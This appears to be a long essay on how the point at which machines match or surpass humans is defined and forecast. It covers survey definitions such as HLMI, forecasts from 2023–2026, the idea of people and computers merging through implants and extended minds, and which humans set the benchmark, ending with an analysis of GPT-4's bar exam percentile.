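A machine that is both better and cheaper always satisfies this condition, but so do many machines that are only better or only cheaper. AI Impacts makes the same point with hairdressers. If machines replaced every hairdresser by offering slightly worse but very cheap haircuts, they would still not count as human-level under a definition that required equal quality.

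AI Impacts objects that if we dropped the quality requirement and counted anything a buyer prefers, many ordinary machines would qualify. A laboratory may pay more for a microscope than for a technician, but nobody thinks the microscope has reached human level. One way to exclude the microscope is to compare the machine and the person on the same task, since it can't do the technician's job.

### What the definitions assume

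The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom introduced the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) in a questionnaire they sent to researchers in 2012 and 2013. They wanted a new term because people already had strong opinions about "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defines HLMI as a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human" and sets no limit on cost.

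Müller and Bostrom later had doubts about this wording. One expert complained of not knowing what a typical human was. They also thought they should perhaps have explained "most", which could mean most professions or the professions that most working people do. The two can differ greatly. In a country with ten professions, machines might master six while nine in ten workers were employed in the other four. "Typical human" could also set a very low standard for skilled work such as surgery, a problem that the levels of Morris and colleagues avoid.

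AI Impacts and its collaborators kept the name HLMI for their 2016 survey but changed its meaning. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper that reported the results, describes HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Most" became "every", "at least as well" became "better", and the machine now had to cost less than a person. Each change can only delay the date when machines meet the definition or leave it where it was. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* says the organisers changed the definition partly because they feared people had taken the old one to mean a fairly low level of performance.

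The same surveys asked about the full automation of labour. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than the people who do it now, and labour is fully automated when every occupation is fully automatable. The word "automated" is a little misleading, because labour counts as fully automated once someone could build the machines and put them to work, even if nobody has.

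OpenAI's charter uses a definition that requires a system to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work" but does not mention cost. "Economically valuable" describes the work, so a system that outperformed people at ruinous expense would still qualify. The charter also doesn't specify which humans the system must outperform. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, adopts a similar definition but requires work "at or above human level", so a machine that only equalled people would qualify.

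Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a narrower definition in 2021. It covered AI that could automate "all of the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement", which he called PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. He argued that such AI could make this century the most important in history even if nobody ever built a fully general machine. PASTA wouldn't need to wait tables or sell houses, and it could be a collection of systems rather than a single machine. Karnofsky did not set a limit on its cost, but a system too expensive to run on a large scale probably wouldn't speed up science very much.

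| Definition | Which human | Which tasks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | A typical human | Most professions | No limit |
| HLMI, AI Impacts | Human workers | Every task | Less than a human |
| Full automation of labour | Human workers | Every occupation | Less than a human |
| AGI, OpenAI's charter | "Humans" | Most economically valuable work | No limit |
| PASTA, Karnofsky | Whoever does the research now | Everything needed to speed up science and technology | No limit |

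The two versions of HLMI also led to different follow-up questions. Müller and Bostrom asked how soon after HLMI a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked instead about machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", and explained that this could mean vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. A machine that worked exactly as well as people for a thousandth of the price would meet AI Impacts' description but not Müller and Bostrom's.

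### The human waiter

A common objection to all these definitions is that people will prefer humans for some jobs, whatever machines can do. Some diners want a human waiter, and many worshippers would not accept a machine as their priest. If a definition requires machines to be able to take over every job, these preferences could prevent machines from ever meeting it.

AI Impacts replies that a few diners who insist on human waiters would make little difference. A definition that required machines to win over those diners would be too strict for what people want to know. AI Impacts therefore told its survey respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to "ignore aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", giving the example of being accepted as a jury member.

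This is a good reply if only a few customers have the preference. If most people wanted human teachers, nurses and priests, and spent much of their income on them, the preference would greatly affect the economy. The surveys' instruction would still be a sensible way to ask what machines can do, but we could infer less from HLMI about how many people have jobs.

It can also be hard to separate being human from doing the job well. Carrying plates is clearly part of a waiter's job that a machine could do, but diners may value a waiter's friendliness partly because it comes from a person. One respondent might exclude friendliness as a human advantage while another expects the machine to supply it, so they would be forecasting slightly different events.

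The instruction also makes HLMI slightly different from the test an employer would use. A restaurant owner whose customers like human waiters would see that as a reason to employ them, and in the formula above this preference raises *v*(human). AI Impacts deliberately leaves the preference out because its surveys are about what machines can do at a given price, not whether anyone will buy them.

### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

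In October 2023 AI Impacts ran what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. It found working email addresses for 18,459 people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them (15%) replied. After a pilot study compared people who were offered payment with people who were not, the organisers offered everyone $50. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results and reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates.

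The organisers asked 1,714 of the respondents about HLMI and 774 others about the full automation of labour. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, showing how the probability rose over time, and then averaged the curves. The averaged curve reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates are not medians of the individual answers, although people often call them medians. If one person gave a 90% chance by 2047 and another gave 10%, their average would be 50%.

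In all three surveys that asked, researchers put full automation of labour decades later than HLMI. The order of the dates is stranger than the size of the gap. An occupation is either a set of tasks or one complicated task, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see what could stop them from doing every occupation. Full automation of labour should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, or very soon after it.

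| Survey | HLMI (50%) | Full automation of labour (50%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues admit they don't know why the gap exists. They mention that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This difference could explain some of the gap, but it could explain all of it only if respondents thought a severe disruption was quite likely.

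The order of the questions seems a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. AI Impacts had noticed in 2016 that asking about particular jobs first "massively changes" the forecasts.

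This doesn't tell us which answer to believe. 2116 might be the more careful answer, because someone who has just tried to think of the last job to be automated has considered the hard cases that "every task" also includes. But thinking about surgeons may bring to mind regulators, hospitals and nervous patients, which the organisers had asked people to ignore. Even specialists can make this mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, although the question excluded adoption. Some respondents may have read the question the same way.

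Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how far their own area of AI had advanced towards human level during their time working in it. Projecting that rate forward without acceleration gave a median of 19 years to human level, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation. However, each researcher judged only one area of AI, and a definition that requires machines to do every task isn't met until the slowest area reaches human level.

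The form of the question also affected the answers, even when the definition stayed the same. The organisers gave half the people fixed probabilities and asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become that likely. They gave the other half fixed numbers of years and asked how likely HLMI was by then. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away (roughly 2040), and the second group's put it 34 years away (roughly 2057). That gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023.

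*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that researchers from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 30 years, while those from North America expected it in 74. The later surveys also found that researchers from Asia expected it sooner.

The long-range forecasts were not closely tied to the short-range ones either. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for 32 particular tasks moved an average of one year earlier, while the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. These shifts are compatible because the dates for HLMI and full automation depend on the hardest tasks, which may not have been among the 32. But they suggest that researchers don't arrive at a date for HLMI by adding up their forecasts for individual tasks.

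Changes of wording also make it difficult to trace opinion over a longer period. Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents gave a median of 2040 for an even chance of HLMI, while the most similar question in the 2016 survey had a median of 2057. The later date does not necessarily mean that researchers had become more pessimistic, because the two surveys defined HLMI differently and questioned different people. AI Impacts thought the later date surprising, given how much machine learning had improved in the meantime, but less so because the definition had become stricter. Nearly half of Müller and Bostrom's replies came from a group who had attended conferences on AGI or its risks.

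### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The 2023 answers are now a record of what researchers believed a year after ChatGPT appeared. More recent forecasts use more precise definitions, and the Forecasting Research Institute has one of the most precise. It regularly questions a panel of AI experts, along with "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 it asked them about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

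- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

This settles all five choices that make up a crossing date. The institute fixed the human standard at the performance of professionals in 2025, so people who improve by using AI can't raise it. The cost limit is looser than HLMI's. In the tax adviser example, a limit of five times the wage would move the crossing date from 2033 to 2031.

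But the question was whether more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, so forecasters had to predict both the technology and the panel's opinion of it. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median expert's probability as 80%. If that majority does agree, the median expert expects it to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

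The forecast dates are conditional ("if it does happen"), so they are earlier than unconditional dates would be. With an 80% chance that it happens at all, the overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so the overall probability would reach 50% around 2057. This is a rough figure, since it combines the medians of separate answers.

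*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post about an earlier question to the same panel, gives an extreme example of how wording can affect such answers. In a survey the institute published in 2023, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. When the question asked for odds of "one in X" and listed the odds of events such as being struck by lightning, the median was about one in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller. Extinction is probably much harder to put a number on than AGI, so we shouldn't expect an effect of that size here.

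Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has separate questions about a weaker and a stronger kind of general AI. Neither question's criteria include wages or jobs, so a system could meet both sets of criteria and still not be worth using for paid work.

The weaker question requires a single system to do four things that a typical college-educated person would find easy. It must pass a fairly undemanding Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, match the 75th percentile of students in the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam), and learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February the business professor Ethan Mollick considered all but the game done. But he credited the three results to three different models, and the question requires one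 system. It also requires that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, which would be hard to establish for a model trained on much of the internet.

The stronger question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a system to do things that at least some humans can do. It must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges ask difficult questions and can send pictures and sound. It must also assemble a complicated model car from instructions and do well on tests of expert knowledge and programming. A public demonstration, a credible statement from the developers or the judgement of a special committee would settle the question.

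At the end of October 2025, the median forecast was October 2027 for the weaker system and June 2033 for the stronger one (Anthony, 2020, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*). The same forecasting community expected "general AI" nearly six years later when the tests were harder. By early December 2026, according to Metaculus, the median for the stronger system was 15 April 2030, more than three years earlier than in October 2025.

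The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, bases some of its definitions directly on an employer's choice. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define an "Automated Coder" as an AI that the leading AI company would keep even if it had to fire its human software engineers to do so. The company is comparing AI without engineers to engineers without AI, so it could prefer the AI and still keep every engineer because it wants both.

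The group's "Superhuman AI Researcher" applies a similar idea to research. A company has one when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that this would probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

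The AI Futures Project requires its white-collar AI to beat top human experts at virtually all tasks, whereas the expert panel's AGI has to beat the 90th percentile on 90% of them. The project's standard is at least as hard to meet in both respects, but the project expects a machine to meet it about two decades earlier, so wording can't explain the difference between the two forecasts. The panel's cost limit and the need for a majority to agree might add a few years. Most of the difference must come from a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve, or from what happened between May and November. Lifland and colleagues say they changed their own minds mainly because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate.

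People who expected faster AI progress have recently made more accurate forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

METR measures how long a software task would take a skilled person, then finds the longest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Experts in the panel's survey predicted that the best model would manage tasks of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3.1 hours. Forecasters who underestimate progress over a few months may still be right about 2050, because the last tasks on the list could be much harder than software.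 But they would need a reason to think so, since most of their errors so far have been underestimates.

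## The view that people and computers will merge

Comparing a machine with a person, by test score or by price, requires being able to tell which is which. In *Will My PC Be Smarter Than I Am?*, an essay for *Time* magazine, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) says that whether computers will be smarter than humans depends both on "what you consider to be a computer" and on what you consider to be human. He expects that by the second half of this century nobody will be able to draw a clear line between the two.

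### From brain capacity to merged minds

Kurzweil begins with raw processing power. He credits the brain with about 100 billion neurons, each neuron with some 1,000 connections, and each connection with about 200 calculations a second. Multiplying these gives

100 billion × 1,000 × 200 = 20 million billion calculations a second.

Kurzweil thinks a computer needs this much power to reach human-level intelligence, but that power alone is not enough. All three inputs are rough, though errors in them matter less if computers improve exponentially. He took computing power to double every 12 to 18 months. At that rate, if the brain were ten times more powerful than he thought, computers would match it only 3.3 to 5 years later. The error could be much larger. *Technological Singularity*, by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), describes a 1992 workshop where some participants put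 the largest computers within a factor of 1,000 of the brain, while others thought they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. At Kurzweil's rate, computers would take 23 to 35 years to make up the difference between those estimates.

Kurzweil proposes creating the software by copying the brain. He expected that by 2030 billions of "nanobots", robots no bigger than blood cells, would travel through the brain's capillaries and record its neurons and connections from close up. Engineers would work out the methods that each region uses, improve them, and run them on hardware more than ten million times faster than the brain's electrochemistry. A computer that learned a skill such as French could also copy it directly to billions of others at once, which a person can't do. This is why Kurzweil thinks that a machine that reaches the human level will immediately surpass it.

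The same nanobots would then make the distinction between people and machines less clear. Kurzweil imagines them staying in the brain, where they would add to its 100 trillion connections, break some of them and link neurons to artificial intelligence. The result would be biological brains with enormous artificial extensions, artificial copies of human brains with extensions of their own, and many mixtures in between.

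| What Kurzweil expected in 2000 | When | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon reaches its limits and another technology takes over | Around 2019 | Growth continued, but on silicon |
| Computers greatly exceed the brain's raw power | 2020s | Met, on his estimate of the brain |
| Detailed maps of the human brain, re-created in computers | 2020s | Not met |
| Nanobots scan the brain from inside | By 2030 | Not met |
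| Brain implants that need no surgery | 2030 | Not met |
| Visiting a website means entering a virtual world | By 2030 | Not met |
| No clear distinction between people and computers | After 2050 | Not yet due |

The Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2 passed 20 million billion arithmetic operations a second in 2013, well ahead of Kurzweil's schedule. He was also right that machines could share what they learn, since a company that trains one model can run copies of it on thousands of computers. Several of his other predictions are not due for a few years, but no one is close to building nanobots that could fulfill them.

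The leading models of 2026 learned from text, images and other data, not from a map of the brain. This weakens Kurzweil's answer, at least for the next few decades. He expected brain scanning to produce both human-level machines and extensions for human brains, so the two would arrive at about the same time. Machines that don't depend on brain scans can reach the human level while people are still quite separate from them, and during that period the question of which is smarter has a definite meaning.

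### Routes that include people

Vinge listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence seven years before Kurzweil's essay. A computer might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, a large network might "wake up" together with its users, people might become so closely connected to computers that they count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Only the first route involves a computer on its own, so someone watching for the day when machines surpass people could miss the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence.

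Vinge used the term "Intelligence Amplification" for reaching superhuman intelligence through computer networks or close connections between people and computers. He thought this would be much easier than building an artificial mind, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. If that pair counts as one intelligence, it was already superhuman at such tests.

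In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a partnership in which people would set goals, suggest hypotheses and judge results while computers did the routine work in between. He had recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. In one case he spent hours converting six sets of experimental results into comparable form, then saw what he needed to know in seconds. He conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, and described the partnership as an interim that might last 10, 15 or 500 years.

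In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), the engineer Douglas Engelbart went further by questioning whether people think unaided even when they have no computer. He treated a trained person and their tools, language and methods as a single unit. Someone might plan and compose a short memo entirely in their head, but a complicated one requires at least pencil and paper, and the drafts affect what the writer thinks of next.

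If Engelbart is right, no human baseline measures an unaided brain. The well-educated adult of Hendrycks and colleagues brings a written language, methods of arithmetic and years of training to every test. Testers can't remove all these aids, but they can decide which others to allow, and Burnell and colleagues' rule that people and machines should get the same tools is a reasonable way to do it.

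### A notebook as part of a mind

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a stronger claim, that a tool can be part of a person's mind. They begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Turning it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to choose the button, and players often do this to find out whether the shape will fit. They then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. It seems natural to count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. The button does the same work, and the only obvious difference is that it is outside the skull.

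Their best-known example concerns beliefs. Inga wants to see an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she consulted her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They identify four features that make this plausible:

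- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He trusts it automatically when he finds it.
- He consciously accepted it at some time in the past, which is why he wrote it down.

They are less sure that the last feature is necessary, since people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

The philosopher Brie Gertler separates the claim about thinking from the claim about beliefs, and considers the second more contentious. One objection is that Otto's link to his notebook is much slower than Inga's link to her memory. Clark and Chalmers answer with the example of Lucy, whose memory is inside her head but slow to respond, and who still knows where the museum is. Vinge wondered whether the speed of a connection might separate oneself from others. Lucy is a problem for that suggestion because a slow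 part of her mind is still hers.

If Clark and Chalmers are right that Otto's notebook is part of his mind, then Otto deserves the credit for knowing the address, though it doesn't follow that the notebook is human. In a comparison with machines, a device that has become part of someone's mind would therefore count towards the human score.

### Which side gets the hybrid

A hybrid is a person and a computer that work so closely that the pair gets the credit. The date when machines surpass humans can change by many years depending on whether the hybrid counts as a human or a computer. In an example with invented numbers, a person scores 60 points on some task. A machine scores 40 in 2026 and gains 5 points a year, while the person and the machine together score 80 in 2026 and gain 2 points a year.

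| Human side | Computer side | First year the computer side is level or ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Machine alone | 2030 |
| Person with machine | Machine alone | 2040 |
| Person alone | Person with machine | 2026 or earlier |

The 2040 date is odd because a machine can never outperform a pair made up of itself and a person who can hand it the whole task and knows when to do so. The machine can at most match such a pair, and only when the person has nothing left to add. Real pairs can do worse than the machine alone, because people sometimes overrule a machine that is right.

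Some definitions already guard against these problems. AI Impacts' definition of HLMI includes the word "unaided", so a hybrid of human and computer doesn't count as a computer. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a 2025 baseline for humans, which means that newer hybrids don't count as human.

Deciding whether a particular case counts as a human or a computer is harder, because people use several tests of what is human. They may look at where something came from, what it is made of, whether it continues a particular person's life, or how the law treats it.

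| Case | Origin | Material | Continuity with a person | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a search engine | Human birth | Body and a separate device | Complete | Person |
| Person with a brain implant | Human birth | Body and some electronics | Complete | Person |
| Genetically enhanced person | Human birth, altered genes | Body | Complete | Person |
| Emulated brain | Copy of a person | Electronics | Disputed | Untested; presumably software |
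| Computer grown from human neurons | Laboratory | Human cells and electronics | None | Equipment |

### Search engines and implants

A person with a search engine is human by all four tests. It is less clear whether the information the search engine can find counts as the person's knowledge. Clark and Chalmers thought that the internet would usually fail their conditions, except for people who were unusually skilled with computers, reliant on them and trusting of them. Smartphones have since made access easy, but most people have never seen, let alone accepted, most of what a search could find. An address saved in someone's phone is much more like an entry in Otto's notebook.

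Letting people search during tests of knowledge raises the score a machine has to beat, so it can delay the date when machines surpass humans. Hendrycks and colleagues give a machine no credit for facts it looks up, and a tester who follows them should apply the same rule to people.

In Silicon Valley, "the merge" means the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. Brain implants already exist. In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, a company that Elon Musk founded. In *The Merge*, the journalist Ashlee Vance describes how a surgeon removed a circular piece of Arbaugh's skull so that a robot could sew fine threads into the part of his brain that controls movement. Arbaugh can now move a cursor by thinking.

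Few people have implants so far. Reuters reported in January 2026 that 21 people were enrolled in Neuralink's trials. In China, about 120 people had lived with implants for more than a month by November, according to 科技区角's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026). Some of these devices are modest. Fudan University's *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) describes NEO, which won approval for sale after a trial with 32 patients and controls an air-powered glove that helps people grasp. NEO has eight electrodes and, according to The Next Web, does not enter the brain.

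Implants now match or beat ordinary ways to operate a computer. Engineers measure cursor speed in bits per second, and ten bits are enough to pick one of 1,024 equally likely targets. According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), able-bodied people using a mouse manage 8 to 10 bits per second. Jin (2026), in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей*, reports that Neuralink reached a record 11.32 bits per second in the autumn.

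That is still far from a merger. Vinge thought that 100 bits per second, nearly nine times Neuralink's record, would greatly help stroke patients, and that a connection through the optic nerve might carry about a million. He doubted that simply putting a dense grid of receivers into an adult brain would add a new high-speed channel. For now, an implant lets its user send commands to a computer slightly faster than a mouse would. This is very valuable to someone who can't use a mouse, but it doesn't make anyone better at reasoning.

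Devices that send information into the brain are at an earlier stage. According to *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon* (zhangguanghua, 2026), Musk said on 3 December that the first person would soon receive an implant that turns a camera's pictures into electrical pulses in the visual part of the brain. It should let blind people see spots of light and give them basic vision. The trials on Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page are all for people with paralysis, severe speech impairment or severe loss of vision. Healthy people have good reason to wait, because a review of safety research, *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026), finds that the groups studied are small, long-term monitoring is incomplete, and no design should be treated as generally safe.

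Nobody doubts that Arbaugh is human, so his implant can affect the crossing date only by raising the human standard. But it can be hard to tell how much of an implant user's performance is the user's own. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a device that works out which finger movements a person is attempting and turns them into letters. One participant typed 22 words a minute with 1.6% of the words wrong, about as accurate as able-bodied typing. Some of that accuracy comes from a predictive language model that corrects the text before it appears. With a much stronger model in the device, a person could pass an examination by attempting to type the first word of each answer, and comparing that person with a machine would then be comparing two language models.

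### Enhanced people and copied brains

A genetically enhanced person would be human by every test in the table, however intelligent, so enhancement affects the crossing date only by changing the human standard that machines must surpass. The size of the effect depends on which human sets that standard. A few hundred enhanced people would hardly change the median adult, but a single one could raise the top level of Morris and colleagues' scale, which requires a machine to outperform 100% of humans. Hassabis's Einstein test would not change. Enhancing embryos would also be slow to have any effect, because a child conceived today won't be an adult until the mid-2040s. Vinge worried instead that improving individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

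An emulated brain is a computer program that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain closely enough to think as that person does. It has a human origin but isn't made of human material. It is difficult to decide whether the copy is the same person as the original. If it remembers the person's childhood and cares about the same people, it has some claim to be that person. But if the original is still alive, both have the same claim, and they can't both be the one person who existed before the copy was made.

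If the copy counts as a computer, emulation would greatly change the crossing date. A faithful copy of a median adult could do every purely mental task that this adult can, so a machine would match that person on the whole list at once. It would meet a cost limit only when the hardware became cheap enough. If the copy counts as human, its arrival would not be a crossing, but it would raise the human standard wherever time matters. A copy that ran a thousand times faster than a brain would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. Vinge called this kind of advantage "weak superhumanity" because a faster mind is not necessarily a deeper one. He doubted that a dog's mind would reach human insights even after a thousand years of thinking.

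Emulating a human brain is the furthest away of these cases. In 2024 researchers completed a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. By Kurzweil's figure, the human brain has about 700,000 times as many. A wiring diagram alone also leaves out some of the information about each neuron's behavior that an emulation would need.

### Computers that contain human neurons

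A computer grown from human neurons is made partly of human cells but has never been a person, while an emulated brain is copied from a person but contains no cells. If material determines what counts as human, the neurons on the chip are human and the emulated brain is a computer. If the criterion is continuity with a person, these classifications are reversed. Most people would probably call the chip a computer, which suggests that they care more about having lived a human life than about cells.

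Simple combinations of human cells and computers already exist. The Australian company Cortical Labs reported in 2022 that human and mouse neurons on a chip had got better at the video game Pong, and in 2025 it launched a computer that contains human neurons. Counting such machines as computers could in principle make the date when computers surpass humans earlier. At present it makes no difference, because electronic computers are far better than these machines at every task on the usual lists.

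Living neurons may matter sooner as a way of connecting brains to electronics. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a design in which neurons from a laboratory sit on the surface of the brain and grow connections down into it. A camera reads the neurons' activity, and light switches them on. In Neuralink's experiments, eleven mice, taken as a group, learned to change a tone by controlling the activity of the added neurons. Sending information into the brain worked less well, and only three of seven mice reached the required standard. Science Corporation, whose founders include two of the patent's inventors, hopes to test a living-neuron device in a person within 16 months.

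A person with a brain implant containing neurons from a laboratory would depend partly on those cells to think. Some patients already live with donated organs, and no one doubts who they are. A thin layer of donated neurons seems similar, but the comparison would be weaker if the person came to depend on that layer for most of their thinking.

### When the human part does almost nothing

The main objection to Kurzweil's view is that the merger might be real at first, but the brain might eventually do almost none of the processing. Suppose that someone attaches hardware as powerful as their brain, and that the hardware doubles in power every year. The brain does half of the processing at the start, about 0.1% after ten years and one millionth after twenty. Kurzweil estimated that a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would have a million times the brain's raw power, so a person who added one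 cubic inch would immediately be almost entirely machine by that measure. It would then be misleading to say that merging had let humans keep up with computers.

Licklider had seen something similar in the control systems of the 1950s, where human operators did mainly the jobs that engineers had failed to automate. He called these systems "humanly extended" machines rather than partnerships. Chris Anderson, the curator of the TED conferences, accepted in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) that the human contribution to a merged intelligence would "gradually fade", but added that by then we may not care.

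Defenders of merging can reply that a part's share of the processing is a poor measure of its contribution. A ship's captain supplies almost none of the power that moves the ship but still decides where it goes. A small biological part could likewise choose the goals that an enormous artificial part pursues. This is a good reply as long as the biological part really makes the choices. Licklider expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years", and a system that understood its owner's wishes better than the owner did might take over that job too.

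In *Why Computers Will Not Take Over the World*, the computer scientist Carlos Gershenson argues that people have always improved themselves through culture, and that machines are part of culture. He concludes that a gradual merger would be "evolution of humans by humans", even if we ended up calling ourselves cyborgs. A person at 60 has little in common with the same person at two, yet nobody says that the adult has replaced the child. Vinge was less confident, and asked what fellow-feeling a vastly expanded mind could have with the one it started as.

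Gershenson's reply may show that the merged being is our descendant, but it doesn't show that the biological part is still keeping up. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto's notebook is part of his thinking partly because he would do worse without it. A similar test for a hybrid would be to disconnect the brain and see whether the rest does worse. If it does, the person is still contributing. Otherwise, the machine has matched the hybrid by itself and has a crossing date like any other machine. The test fails only for a mind with no biological part left to disconnect, and then the answer depends on whether a copy of a person is a person.

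## Which humans set the bar

Few comparisons between people and machines involve brain implants or copied minds, so it is usually clear which side is human. It still matters a great deal which humans the machine is compared with. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, observes that "super-human performance" could mean doing a task better than the average person, the average expert, any individual, or humanity as a whole. A chess program that beats a typical adult but loses to every grandmaster is superhuman only if the standard is the average person.

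People also use standards that aren't on Burden's list. These are the main candidates, roughly from the least demanding to the most.

| Human standard | Who that is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained adult | Someone who has never practised the task | Members of the public trying an unfamiliar puzzle |
| Skilled adult | Someone who has learned to do it | Law graduates sitting the bar exam |
| Expert | Someone who does it for a living | A professional programmer |
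| Best living person | The champion | Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Team | Several people who divide the work or check one another | A group of leading AI researchers |
| Organisation | Many people with shared records, money and equipment | A company that designs aircraft |
| All of humanity | Everyone, including what earlier generations wrote down | The mathematicians who have tried to solve a famous problem |

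The order is only rough, because a bigger group isn't always a harder opponent. In 1999 Kasparov won a chess game over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. A group's strength depends on how it combines its members' abilities, and a vote can easily reject the best player's idea.

How well each of these people performs also depends on whether they have tools, time and a reason to try hard. A translator with a dictionary, a whole day and a professional fee is much harder for a machine to beat than the same translator with no dictionary, ten minutes and no pay.

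A hypothetical example shows roughly how far apart the standards for individuals are. Suppose that skill at a task follows a bell curve, and that a machine starts level with the median person and gains one standard deviation a year. It passes the 90th percentile after 1.3 years, the best person in a thousand after 3.1 years, and the best of the world's eight billion people after 6.3 years. Going from a thousand people to eight billion adds only about three years because extreme ability quickly becomes rare on a bell curve. On tasks that a few people have practised for decades and most have never tried, the gap between the median and the champion could be much wider.

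### The bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024), Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at MIT, asked which test-takers these were. He found that OpenAI had not explained how it calculated the percentile, and that the body that writes the exam does not publish percentiles.

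GPT-4's score of 298 is close to the 90th percentile on an unofficial chart from a February bar exam in Illinois. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they tend to score much lower. Martínez estimated how the same score would rank among other groups of test-takers.

| GPT-4 compared with | Percentile, whole exam | Percentile, essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90th | about 69th |
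| July test-takers | about 68th | about 48th |
| First-time test-takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Those who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

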